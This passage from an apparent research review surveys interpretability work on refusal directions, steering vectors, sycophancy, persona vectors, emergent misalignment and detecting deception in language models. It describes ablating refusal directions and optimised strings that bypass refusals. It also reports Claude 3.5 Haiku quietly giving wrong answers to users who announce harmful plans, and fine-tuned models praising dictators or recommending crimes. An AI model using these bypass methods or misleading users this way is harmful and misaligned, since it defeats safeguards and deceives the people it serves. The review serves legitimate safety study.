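Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. If **b**₁ and **b**₂ are two refusal directions at right angles, and every mixture of them with no negative coefficients, such as 0.6**b**₁ + 0.8**b**₂, also controls refusal, then the directions form a wedge. The same shape in more dimensions is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cone controlled refusal poorly, though this decline was smaller in larger models.

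A five-dimensional cone could still be one mechanism that responds to changes along five different directions. The directions are at right angles, but this does not make them independent, because later layers can mix them. Suppose an activation is (3,4), and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second. The second number becomes 5.5. If we ablate the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0,4), and the second number stays at 4. The researchers saw the same effect in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

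They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one doesn't change how closely the activations align with the other at any layer. They found several refusal directions that were independent of the original one and of each other in this sense. Each was weaker on its own, but in Gemma 2 2B their effects added up, and ablating four or more together stopped more refusals than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

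The added effect is good but not conclusive evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions to reproduce the same sample replies, which they had generated with the old direction. A search this flexible might also find directions that the model never uses. To check, they optimised strings of text to suppress one of the new directions, and these strings got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. Some text can therefore move the activations along that direction, but ordinary prompts may not, since these strings were found by optimisation.

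### From "steers X" to "represents X"

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows how much such a search can find by training a single steering vector to produce a different behaviour at each of four strengths. At one strength, for example, it makes the model's replies negative in tone. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for a different task, but whose sum steered for an unrelated third task.

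These results contradict two assumptions many researchers make, that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. They also undercut the common inference that if adding a direction makes a model do X, the direction represents X. For Hewitt's first vector, this inference gives four different answers, depending on its strength. A researcher who had tried only one strength would have named the vector after a single behaviour, and a clean experiment would have supported the name.

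Critics could object that Hewitt built these vectors to misbehave, so they may be weak evidence about the directions a model actually uses. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to call an average of activations or an autoencoder feature more natural, and invites critics to define "natural". Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear.

The objection still applies somewhat to difference in means. Arditi and colleagues selected their direction by its effects on refusal, but they chose from a limited set of candidates, one for each layer and token position, and had not tuned those candidates to change the output. If the candidates had nothing to do with refusal, it would be a surprising coincidence for one in so small a set to both stop and cause refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues did tune their directions, so Hewitt's result applies more strongly to the cones. But they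 define a refusal direction as one along which refusal becomes steadily more likely as the strength increases, and a vector that switches between four behaviours should fail that test. Trying several strengths is an easy precaution when steering a model.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested the same inference with sparse autoencoders. If a steering vector represents a concept, an autoencoder should break the vector down into features for that concept. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods in Gemma 2 2B, the matching features appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The steering vectors may not represent the concepts, but the autoencoder's dictionary may also be a poor guide to the model's concepts.

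### Refusal features

Sparse autoencoders can still help identify which features matter for refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they selected the ten features closest to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each feature affected the start of the reply and kept the twenty with the largest effects.

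They did this separately for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Intervening on these shared features bypassed refusals better than intervening on the features specific to a category, even for requests in that category. Yeo and colleagues take the shared features to represent refusal, and the category-specific ones to represent harmful concepts, such as violence or drugs, that activate the refusal features. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do.

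The sorting rule is rough, since a general "this is harmful" feature would appear in every category and count as a refusal feature. The method also starts from features near the refusal direction, so it would miss any mechanism far from that direction.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that some refusal features in instruction-tuned versions of the same two models are redundant and stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. A feature may therefore have been causing refusal even if ablating it leaves refusal intact, because a backup may have taken over. This may explain why Llama 2 7B kept refusing without the six attention heads in the 2023 experiments.

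### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe the most detailed of these mechanisms in *Circuits Updates*. It produces replies that don't look like refusals. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. They then put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model still picked an option instead of declining, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers call this effect harm pressure.

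They read the model's activations with a dictionary of features, much like a sparse autoencoder's, and tested three explanations. The results counted against one of them, that the harmful statement changed which answer the model represents as correct. Haiku has a feature that is active on correct answers, and although it weakened under harm pressure, it was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases.

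The model might also have selected the right answer and then flipped it at a late stage. To test this, the researchers looked at the attention heads that normally carry the right answer forward. An attention head scores each earlier token by how well a "query" computed at the current token matches a "key" computed at the earlier one, and it reads mostly from the tokens that score highest. On an ordinary question, a query for a multiple-choice answer matches the key for a correct answer, so the head reads from the right option. If the flip came late, the heads would still favour the right option under harm pressure, but they often favoured the wrong one.

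The remaining explanation was that refusal features interfere with these heads. The researchers traced most of the interference to a single feature they call "refuse and redirect", which in ordinary text is active when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When this feature is part of the query, it lowers the attention scores of tokens whose keys contain harm-detection features. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature has almost no direct effect on the "correct answer" feature.

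This can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right option scores 5 and the wrong one 2. The right option also looks more harmful in this context, so it loses 4 points while the wrong one loses 0.5. The totals are now 1 and 1.5, so the head reads from the wrong option.

When Goel and colleagues weakened the "refuse and redirect" feature, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. They got the same result when they changed only the queries in some middle-layer attention heads. This second result is the best evidence in the study, because such a narrow change is unlikely to cause side effects elsewhere in the model.

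Turning down harm detection on the right option did not reliably restore the right answer, although turning it up on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may detect harm across many layers, so suppressing one feature is not enough. Parts of the activation that their dictionary does not capture also interact with the refusal feature. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

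*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* describes a similar competition with a different outcome. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that stated no harmful intent. Both models answered questions that they often refused in open-ended form, and they were right about as often as on other questions. When the researchers silenced the answer-selecting heads in Llama, the probability of a refusal's first word rose from under 1% to about 5%. This suggests that selecting an answer mostly kept refusal from forming in Llama, whereas refusal interfered with the answer in Haiku, where the harmful intent was stated.

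Haiku's behaviour is closer to deception than an ordinary refusal is, because a user who trusted the reply would form a false belief even though the model's activations still marked the right option. The behaviour also resembles the deliberately poor work that Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to pass off as its best.

Strategic deception also requires the false belief to serve some aim. Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether the behaviour was "genuinely strategic", but nothing in the mechanism they found represents what the user will believe or do next. The model's accuracy of 48.1% also looks more like interference than a plan. Guessing between two options gives 50%, while a model that represented the right answer and aimed to mislead could score close to 0%. The two-option format may partly explain the behaviour, because a model trained to refuse and suggest something safer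 has only one alternative to suggest.

Even a simple mechanism could serve a purpose. Training may have rewarded the model for withholding answers from people who announce harmful plans, and the wrong answers would mislead those people whether or not the model represents their beliefs. The base model scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so the effect appeared during later training, but Goel and colleagues do not know which examples produced it. It would help to know whether Haiku defends the wrong answer when asked to explain it, and whether it errs less often when the user could easily check the answer.

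The study is a modest success in applying methods from refusal research to another problem. The researchers used features and steering, which had already been used on refusal, to explain a failure of honesty that a search for refusal phrases would have missed. The study is weaker evidence that findings about refusal also transfer, because a model could mislead someone without using any refusal feature. The researchers also found the same pattern in requests for a medical diagnosis and for a fake invoice, where the model openly redirects the user.

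### What the label "refused" hides

A yes-or-no count of refusals would record Haiku's wrong answers as compliance. It can also hide differences among refusals, and among the answers given instead. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studied how eight models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Most of these people are not asking for anything harmful, and a model that refuses to engage may be failing them.

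The researchers distinguished explicit refusals from replies that only refer the person elsewhere and from generic replies that do not engage with the disclosure. They also had a second AI model check each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

They computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, leaving out anything related to suicide or self-harm. It still predicted which disclosures a model would refuse. In the two models that refused most, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation). They then ablated the direction and, separately, gave the models a response protocol developed with clinicians. The table shows the results for a sample of Reddit posts deliberately chosen to include many that the models had refused.

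| Model | Condition | Explicit refusal | Any refusal | At least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Unchanged | 19.7% | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | Direction ablated | 0.5% | 18.6% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | Clinical guidance | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unchanged | 18.6% | 34.0% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direction ablated | 0.0% | 0.3% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clinical guidance | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

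In Phi-4-mini, ablation removed almost all explicit refusals but only about half of refusals in the broader sense. Counting only phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have made it look like a near-complete success. In both models, ablation also made replies less likely to mention the risk of suicide or self-harm and more likely to contain a fault. Some of the increase in faults may have arisen because a reply that engages gives the judge more to criticise. But the models also engaged under clinical guidance, and the judge then found faults in only about 3% of replies.

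Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues also tested whether the clinical guidance works by lowering activations along the refusal direction. They gave Phi-4-mini the guidance but raised its activations along that direction by the amount the guidance had lowered them. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but the judge still found faults in only 3.7% of replies, so most of the improvement did not depend on that direction.

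## Experiments that apply the same methods to sycophancy, hallucination and other traits

The difference-in-means method needs only two sets of text that differ in the trait of interest, so it isn't specific to refusal. Researchers have applied it and closely related methods to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (stating things that are false or unsupported), bias, power seeking and dozens of other traits. These experiments are the most direct evidence about whether the methods work beyond refusal. The difference-in-means method often yields a vector that changes behaviour, but the same vector may predict or explain that behaviour poorly.

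### One benchmark for refusal, hallucination and bias

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used five steering methods to try to suppress refusal and reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. After each intervention, they tested the model on all nine areas of their benchmark, which also include sycophancy and similar social behaviours, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgment.

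Three of the five methods use difference in means to find a direction. One ablates the direction, setting each activation's component along it to zero, as in the 2024 refusal study. Another sets that component to a typical value instead, and the third adds the direction to the activation. The remaining two methods find the direction along which the activations, or the differences between them, vary most, and add it to the activation.

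They measure success by what they call effectiveness, the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves: (new score − old score) / (1 − old score). A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 is 0.4 of a possible 0.8, so the effectiveness is 0.5. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 also counts as 0.5, because it is 0.1 of a possible 0.2. They measure side effects by squaring the change in score on every dataset outside the target area, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If steering raises one unrelated score by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1, the average change is zero, but this measure gives 0.1.

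Refusal was the easiest behavior to steer. The two methods that remove the difference-in-means direction had an effectiveness above 0.5 in Llama and Qwen, but not in Gemma. Steering against bias always had an effectiveness below 0.2, perhaps because the models already scored well without it. The results for hallucination were inconclusive. On factual questions, steering did almost nothing in Gemma and Qwen, but two methods improved Llama's score by roughly 50%. On tasks that required staying faithful to a supplied text, the results again depended heavily on the model and the method.

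However, steering refusal with the three methods that add a vector produced side effects larger than the gain in all three models. The methods that did best on refusal are the ones researchers had developed on it, and they had no similar advantage on hallucination. Siu and colleagues suggest that difference in means suits refusal because refusal has a sharp boundary and plenty of contrasting prompts, while hallucination is not a single property. They add that their data can't distinguish this explanation from several others.

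The comparison is also uneven, because damaging a behaviour is usually easier than improving one. The refusal intervention succeeded if it broke a safeguard, so that models which had complied with under 5% of harmful requests complied with many more, while the hallucination and bias interventions had to make the model better. The researchers did not test adding the refusal direction, because this is known to make models refuse everything, and they warn that the result is specific to the directions they tested.

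Suppressing refusal had side effects on nearly everything else that was measured. It made models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations, and it lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. It made Llama much more biased but hardly affected bias in Qwen. Earlier studies had mostly checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, which covers only a small part of this range.

### Acting out a trait and having it

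Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to increase 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found that hallucination, power seeking and sycophancy were among the most steerable. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for something neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They took the difference between the two sets' average activations and added it to the model's activations at layer 15. A second model scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

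Behaviours that Bas and Novak class as misalignment averaged 71.3 with steering and 69.4 when they prompted the model to play the part. Steering did much worse than prompting with public figures such as Marie Curie, scoring 51.4 against 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. In their discussion they list deception among the most steerable behaviours, but in their results they report the largest gains for hallucination, power seeking and sycophancy. In an earlier experiment on steering strength in the same paper, misalignment behaviours peaked lower than personas and matters of style.

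The two studies measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Siu and colleagues tested whether a model made fewer false statements. Bas and Novak had a judge score how much the text looked like hallucination, and steering raised that score by more than 60 points. Steering also cut the average coherence of replies from about 88 to 49, and their relevance from around 80 to 44. A model that no longer responds to the question will produce many unsupported statements, so some of the 60-point increase may reflect a general decline in the quality of the replies.

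The difference between showing a trait and having it matters more for power seeking and deception. Bas and Novak built their vectors from text written under instructions to show the trait, and they scored the output on how visibly it did so. A high score for deception therefore means that the model wrote like a deceptive character. If the deception is obvious to the judge, it would probably not fool anyone else, and the set-up gives the model no goal that deceiving someone would serve. The experiment shows that models have a steerable representation of deceptive text. This is some progress, because a model might use the same representation when it deceives of its own accord, but the experiment does not test whether it does.

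Bas and Novak also checked whether vectors from more widely separated examples steer better. They found no sign of this across the 50 behaviours, where the correlation was −0.05. Probes rely on this separation, so a trait that is easy to read off the activations may not be easy to steer.

### Persona vectors

Bas and Novak followed the persona vectors method, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in 2025. It is closely based on the method from the refusal study, which Andy Arditi led. The main change is that researchers usually average activations over the words of the answer instead of reading them at the end of the prompt. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes the persona vectors result as the clearest of its kind, because researchers can use the vectors both to strengthen or weaken a trait and to predict how fine-tuning will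 shift it.

Predicting a shift goes beyond what the 2024 study showed for refusal, and it could help a developer notice that a batch of training data is making a model more sycophantic. *PERSONA* (2026), by other researchers, found that vectors for traits such as "outgoing" changed a model's scores on a standard personality questionnaire almost in proportion to the steering strength, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits.

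Nadaf also lists three limits that Chen and colleagues report. The first is that most of the correlation between a vector's reading and the trait comes from telling types of prompt apart. Suppose half of a set of replies come from a model told to flatter and half from a model told to be frank. The vector will separate the two halves, so it will look like a good detector across the whole set, but it may be much worse at identifying which replies within either half actually flattered the user. An overseer looking for deception needs to detect it among replies to the same type of prompt, because a deceptive model will not come with a prompt that reveals the deception. The second limit is that steering against a trait at one layer does not always keep a model from acquiring it, and the third is that undesirable traits tend to rise and fall together.

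The method also needs a model that displays the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure could not extract a vector for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model could be used instead. This may be the same problem that difference in means had in Bashkir, where the model seldom refused.

Persona vectors may have a different origin from refusal directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas through pretraining, before the model is taught to be an assistant. According to Nadaf, such vectors appear within a small fraction of pretraining, and the early versions can still steer the finished model, although their cosine similarity with the final ones is only about 0.3. Their early appearance makes sense if a model needs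 to represent many kinds of character to predict text by many kinds of people. That also gives some reason to expect any model trained on human writing to represent deceptive characters.

Chen and colleagues proposed adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards. If the vector already pushes the model towards sycophancy, the weights need to change less to fit sycophantic training examples, so less sycophancy remains once the vector is removed. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested this on three Qwen3.5 models, using a sparse autoencoder feature instead of a difference in means. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In the largest model, adding the feature during training left 62% less sycophancy than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, while subtracting modest amounts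 of it left more. At higher strengths, though, random features reduced sycophancy in that model at least as much as the chosen one, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the feature represents sycophancy.

Wang, Zou and Wu tested whether making a model less sycophantic would also make it refuse more harmful requests, as it might if some harmful compliance comes from eagerness to please. Reducing sycophancy mostly did not increase refusals. In the largest model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 percentage points and refusals rose by 1.7. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1. The link appeared only when they added a line to each harmful request that praised the model or expressed disappointment while urging it to comply. Ordinary sycophancy training had lowered refusals of these requests by 27.7 points in the largest model, and a selected version trained with the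 feature recovered 26.4 of those points. Some training recipes in this last experiment were exploratory, so the size of the recovery needs replication.

### Refusal and sycophancy circuits in one model

Most of these studies stop after showing that steering works. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) also asked whether the model uses the steering direction to produce the behaviour. They compared refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used a difference-in-means direction for refusal and two for sycophancy, one from the end of the prompt and one averaged over the response, as in the persona vectors work.

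They call an activation's score along a direction its coordinate. For each trait, they looked for two circuits. The reconstruction circuit is the set of connections between model parts that produce the coordinate in earlier layers. The transmission circuit is the set of later connections that carry a change in the coordinate through to the words of the reply. They estimated how much each connection contributed and kept the highest-scoring ones. They counted a circuit as faithful if it recovered at least 85% of the effect under study when the rest of the model ran on altered activations.

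| | Refusal | Sycophancy, prompt direction | Sycophancy, response direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier connections that rebuild the coordinate | 699 of 260,956 (0.27%) | 16,451 of 260,956 (6.3%) | 14,656 of 471,191 (3.1%) rebuild only 77% |
| Later connections that carry steering | 8,000 of 194,117 (4.1%) | not reported | 2,998 of 70,157 (4.3%) |

As the second row shows, steering along the response direction lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100. Restricting the steering to the 2,998 connections gave a score of 39.4, while restricting it to the same number of random connections gave 79.7. Judged by steering alone, sycophancy would look about as tractable as refusal.

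In the first row, rebuilding the refusal coordinate took 699 connections. Sycophancy took more than 16,000 for one direction, and no size tested reached the 85% standard for the other. Small sets of connections could rebuild the sycophancy coordinates when the researchers did not require the connections to form complete paths from the start of the network. But these sets included connections right next to the coordinate, so they do little to explain how the model computes it from the text.

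The researchers then tested how much of each behaviour the coordinate accounts for. For refusal, they disabled the 3,000 connections most important to the coordinate. The log-odds of a refusal at the end of the prompt fell from 4.943 to −9.734, where a positive number means a refusal is more likely than not. They then set the coordinate back to its normal value at every token of the prompt and left everything else disrupted. The log-odds rose to 4.099, recovering 94.2% of the drop.

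The sycophancy experiment used the same questions with an instruction to be sycophantic and with an instruction not to be, and measured how far the first instruction shifted the model's preference towards a stored sycophantic answer. It then replaced parts of the activation from the sycophantic run with the matching parts from the other run. Replacing only the coordinate along the direction removed 29.73% of the shift. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.51%, and replacing the whole activation at that layer removed 80.80%. The direction therefore has a causal role in sycophancy, but most of the difference between the two runs lies outside it.

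The 94.2% for refusal and the 29.73% for sycophancy come from tests too different to show how much the two traits differ in simplicity. In the refusal test, the researchers damaged the model by disabling the connections that feed the coordinate, so it is not very surprising that restoring the coordinate repaired most of the damage. In the sycophancy test, they compared two natural runs that could differ in any way. The matching test for refusal would swap the coordinate between a harmful request and a similar harmless one. The 2024 study did something close to this when it moved harmless prompts to the harmful average along the direction, and the models refused, so refusal might well do better than sycophancy on a matched test too.

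Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu describe the 94.2% as recovery from one specific kind of damage, on one measure taken at the end of the prompt, and say it does not show that natural refusal is one-dimensional. They also warn against comparing connection counts between circuits that start and end in different places. The comparison between 699 and 16,451 is more reliable than most, because both circuits run from the first layer to layer 15 and draw on the same 260,956 connections, but the researchers disrupted the two coordinates in different ways. They studied one model, instructed it to act sycophantically, and measured the sycophancy with one automated judge.

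### A direction that vanished on new questions

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied sycophancy in models that had not been instructed to be sycophantic. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer with a stock line such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively. When the first answer was wrong, they switched to the correct one only about 13% of the time.

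The researchers then looked for a direction that would predict, just before the second answer, whether the model was about to give in. Their pilot with Qwen had 26 cases of giving in and 26 of holding firm, from 13 questions. Difference in means gave a direction with an AUROC of 0.81, but they had computed that score on the same cases they used to find the direction, and almost all of its apparent predictive power came from overfitting.

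For example, suppose the activations were pure noise, with 1,536 independent numbers per case (as many as this model has per token), each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. There would then be no real difference between the two groups. We get the direction by averaging the 26 cases in each group and subtracting one average from the other. Each case makes up 1/26 of its own group's average, so its score along the direction includes the case's squared length divided by 26, or about 1,536/26 = 59. This term always moves the score towards the correct group. The other 51 cases contribute random amounts with a combined standard deviation of only about 11, so the direction would sort its own 52 cases almost perfectly. A new case is not part of either average, so its score has no such term, and the direction would sort new cases no better than chance.

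Real activations are less extreme than this because their values are correlated and behave like a smaller set of independent values. But the pilot showed the same signs. The AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer, which would be odd for a real signal, and the score at the chosen layer fell from 0.79 to 0.62 as the sample grew from 52 to 355 cases.

The remedy is to score each case with a direction computed without it. Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions, because cases from the same question share most of their text and a direction could reflect the question instead of the behaviour. They also repeated the procedure with 20 random shuffles of the labels to see what scores arise by chance. With this cross-validation, the best AUROC on the full sample was 0.582 in Qwen, just above the 0.574 they required to rule out chance. In Llama it was 0.548, below the corresponding 0.581.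 Both scores were well below 0.70, the minimum they had set in advance for a usable direction, so they did not test ablation.

To show that the procedure could find a direction at all, they tested it on whether the prompt contained a challenge, a property that was certainly present. The AUROC was 1.0 in both models. This rules out a broken pipeline, but the test was easy because prompts with a challenge are also longer and formatted differently. The method could still have missed a subtler signal with about 350 cases.

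The models are also very small, and the researchers say that a direction may exist in larger ones, in individual attention heads, or in some form that a single line can't capture. In the independent replication of the 2024 refusal study, single directions at most weakened refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, one of the two models here. The failure may therefore be due as much to the models' size as to sycophancy. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the same validation on both traits in the same models at several sizes.

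Arditi and colleagues chose and tested their 2024 refusal direction on fresh prompts, so their result avoids the weakness of scoring a direction on its own training data. Researchers have since applied the same method to traits with far fewer examples, probably including deception, where that shortcut is more tempting.

### Several behaviours called sycophancy

Other studies have found sycophancy directions that work on new examples, though they define the trait differently. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told Llama 3 8B "I think cats are better than dogs" and, in a separate conversation, the reverse. On seven such topics, the model agreed with both sides an average of 93% of the time. The activations just before the reply predicted whether the model would agree on new topics, with an AUROC of 0.81. Buchan then computed a steering direction by subtracting the average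 activation for agreement from the average for disagreement.

Steering along Buchan's direction cut agreement on those topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Standard tests would have missed the second effect because they present only the false side of a factual question, which the model already rejected. So the direction represents something like disagreement in general, and sycophantic agreement is easier to reduce than agreement based on facts. Buchan found that the activations for the two kinds of agreement occupy largely different regions, but the steering direction overlaps with both about equally. The activations therefore contain the information needed to distinguish the two kinds, but steering along this direction can't use it.

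The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. The 93% figure came from a prompt that asked the model to respond as "a friend having a casual conversation". With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with both sides only 5% of the time. Under that prompt, even half the steering strength lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

The refusal direction seems less specific than Buchan suggests. Buchan contrasts it with sycophancy, saying it "appears specific" across 13 models. But adding it made Gemma 7B warn against yoga, the counterpart of doubting that the Earth is round, and Siu and colleagues then found that removing it had side effects on almost everything they measured. Refusal may have looked more specific partly because researchers had not yet run an equally demanding test.

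Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied a third version of sycophancy, in which a user gives a short biography and an opinion and the model chooses whether to agree. They computed directions from 450 multiple-choice items in three open models and tested them on 20 open-ended prompts about misguided plans and beliefs. Adding the direction raised the average sycophancy score from 23 to about 50 in SmolLM3 3B and from about 22 to 42 in Tülu 3 8B, but barely changed it in OLMo 3 7B. Subtracting it had a clear effect only in OLMo, where the score fell from 27 to 16.

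Yang, Zehr and colleagues then used the directions to score the data from each stage of the models' training, which researchers had not done with refusal. They found that the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Many people blame sycophancy on this stage, in which developers train a model towards the replies that people rate more highly. The datasets that scored highest along the directions came from the earlier stage of training on example answers. They treat the scores as suggestive, because a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour. Still, this is a good example of using a method from refusal research to answer a new question, and the behavioural tests independently support the answer.

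### A shared direction for emergent misalignment

The best evidence that the methods used to study refusal also work on other traits comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Later researchers got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

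In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for a direction behind emergent misalignment, and Nadaf describes their results in detail. They computed difference-in-means directions for several models fine-tuned from the same starting model, each on different data. The directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one of them at every layer cut a model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in two other models, fine-tuned on different data, removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

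This result is close to a repeat of the refusal result, and it is stronger in one respect, because a direction from one model worked in others, while Arditi and colleagues computed a new direction for each model. However, the models here were all modified copies of one original, so their agreement is less surprising than agreement between models from different developers would be. Soligo and colleagues also point out that one effective direction does not rule out a more complex representation, and later work found a more complex representation for refusal.

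Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, extended the comparison from directions to attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ranked the heads in each by how much they contributed to that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model.

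| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads account for much of the behaviour in two of the copies and less in the third. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the direction may partly reflect the content or style of the answers used to derive it. Still, the heads chosen with the direction did better than all ten random sets in every copy. In the original search for a refusal circuit, by contrast, silencing the most influential heads did not stop refusals.

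Emergent misalignment shares most of the features that make refusal convenient to study. A single prompt brings it out, and researchers can produce as many examples as they like. Anyone can recognise it in the answer, because a model that recommends a crime does so openly. The methods' success with emergent misalignment therefore shows that they can work on a trait more worrying than refusal, but not that they can work on one that is harder to detect.

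Nadaf's own experiments test where the shared direction comes from. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training, the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. In four unrelated subjects, the differences fell in much the same small set of directions.

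Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This suggests that the harmful training mostly strengthens a reckless character that the model could already represent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a compatible result for honesty. Adding an honesty vector from a normal Llama 3.3 70B to a misaligned copy lowered misaligned answers from about 41% to between 21% and 24%.

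But when Nadaf removed the directions only after the harmful training, just 36% of the misalignment went away. Soligo and colleagues removed nearly all of it at that stage, but they computed their direction from a model that was already misaligned. Directions found in advance were good at preventing the trait but much worse at removing it once the model had learned it. This matters for anyone who hopes to find a deception direction in today's models and use it on a future one.

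Prevention also had a drawback, because with the directions removed, the model no longer learned to give the bad advice in its training data. Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to portray a bad character at all, and did not run the test that would distinguish the two. A model that can't portray bad characters might be worse at writing fiction or at recognising bad advice from someone else.

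## Why deception is harder to label and detect than refusal

Researchers could score most of the traits in these experiments by reading a model's replies. Strategic deception can't be scored that way, because the same sentence can be deceptive from one model and an honest mistake from another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the example of a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have no accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have the right information but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be giving the user a false belief in the supplement to keep them engaged. The reply is the same in all three cases, but only the last is strategic deception.

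### The missing labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception is the difficulty of labelling replies as deceptive or honest. Researchers need replies with known labels to measure a detector's accuracy. Calling a reply strategic deception means claiming that the model believes something other than what it says and is trying to bring something about by misleading someone. Smith and colleagues think such claims are hard to establish for current models, and that in the worst case there may be no fact that settles them.

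Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. They are unsure about both the aims and the beliefs of a language model. A chat model also only writes text, so it takes no separate action that would show which of two contradictory statements it believes.

### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of animal deception that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986. The lowest level is passive deception, as when a stick insect fools predators by its shape, which it cannot help doing. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but is still an instinct or a learned habit. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog that wants to play in the garden may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, just because whining has worked before. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts to affect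 someone else's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing. Only tactical deception is strategic in the sense that worries safety researchers.

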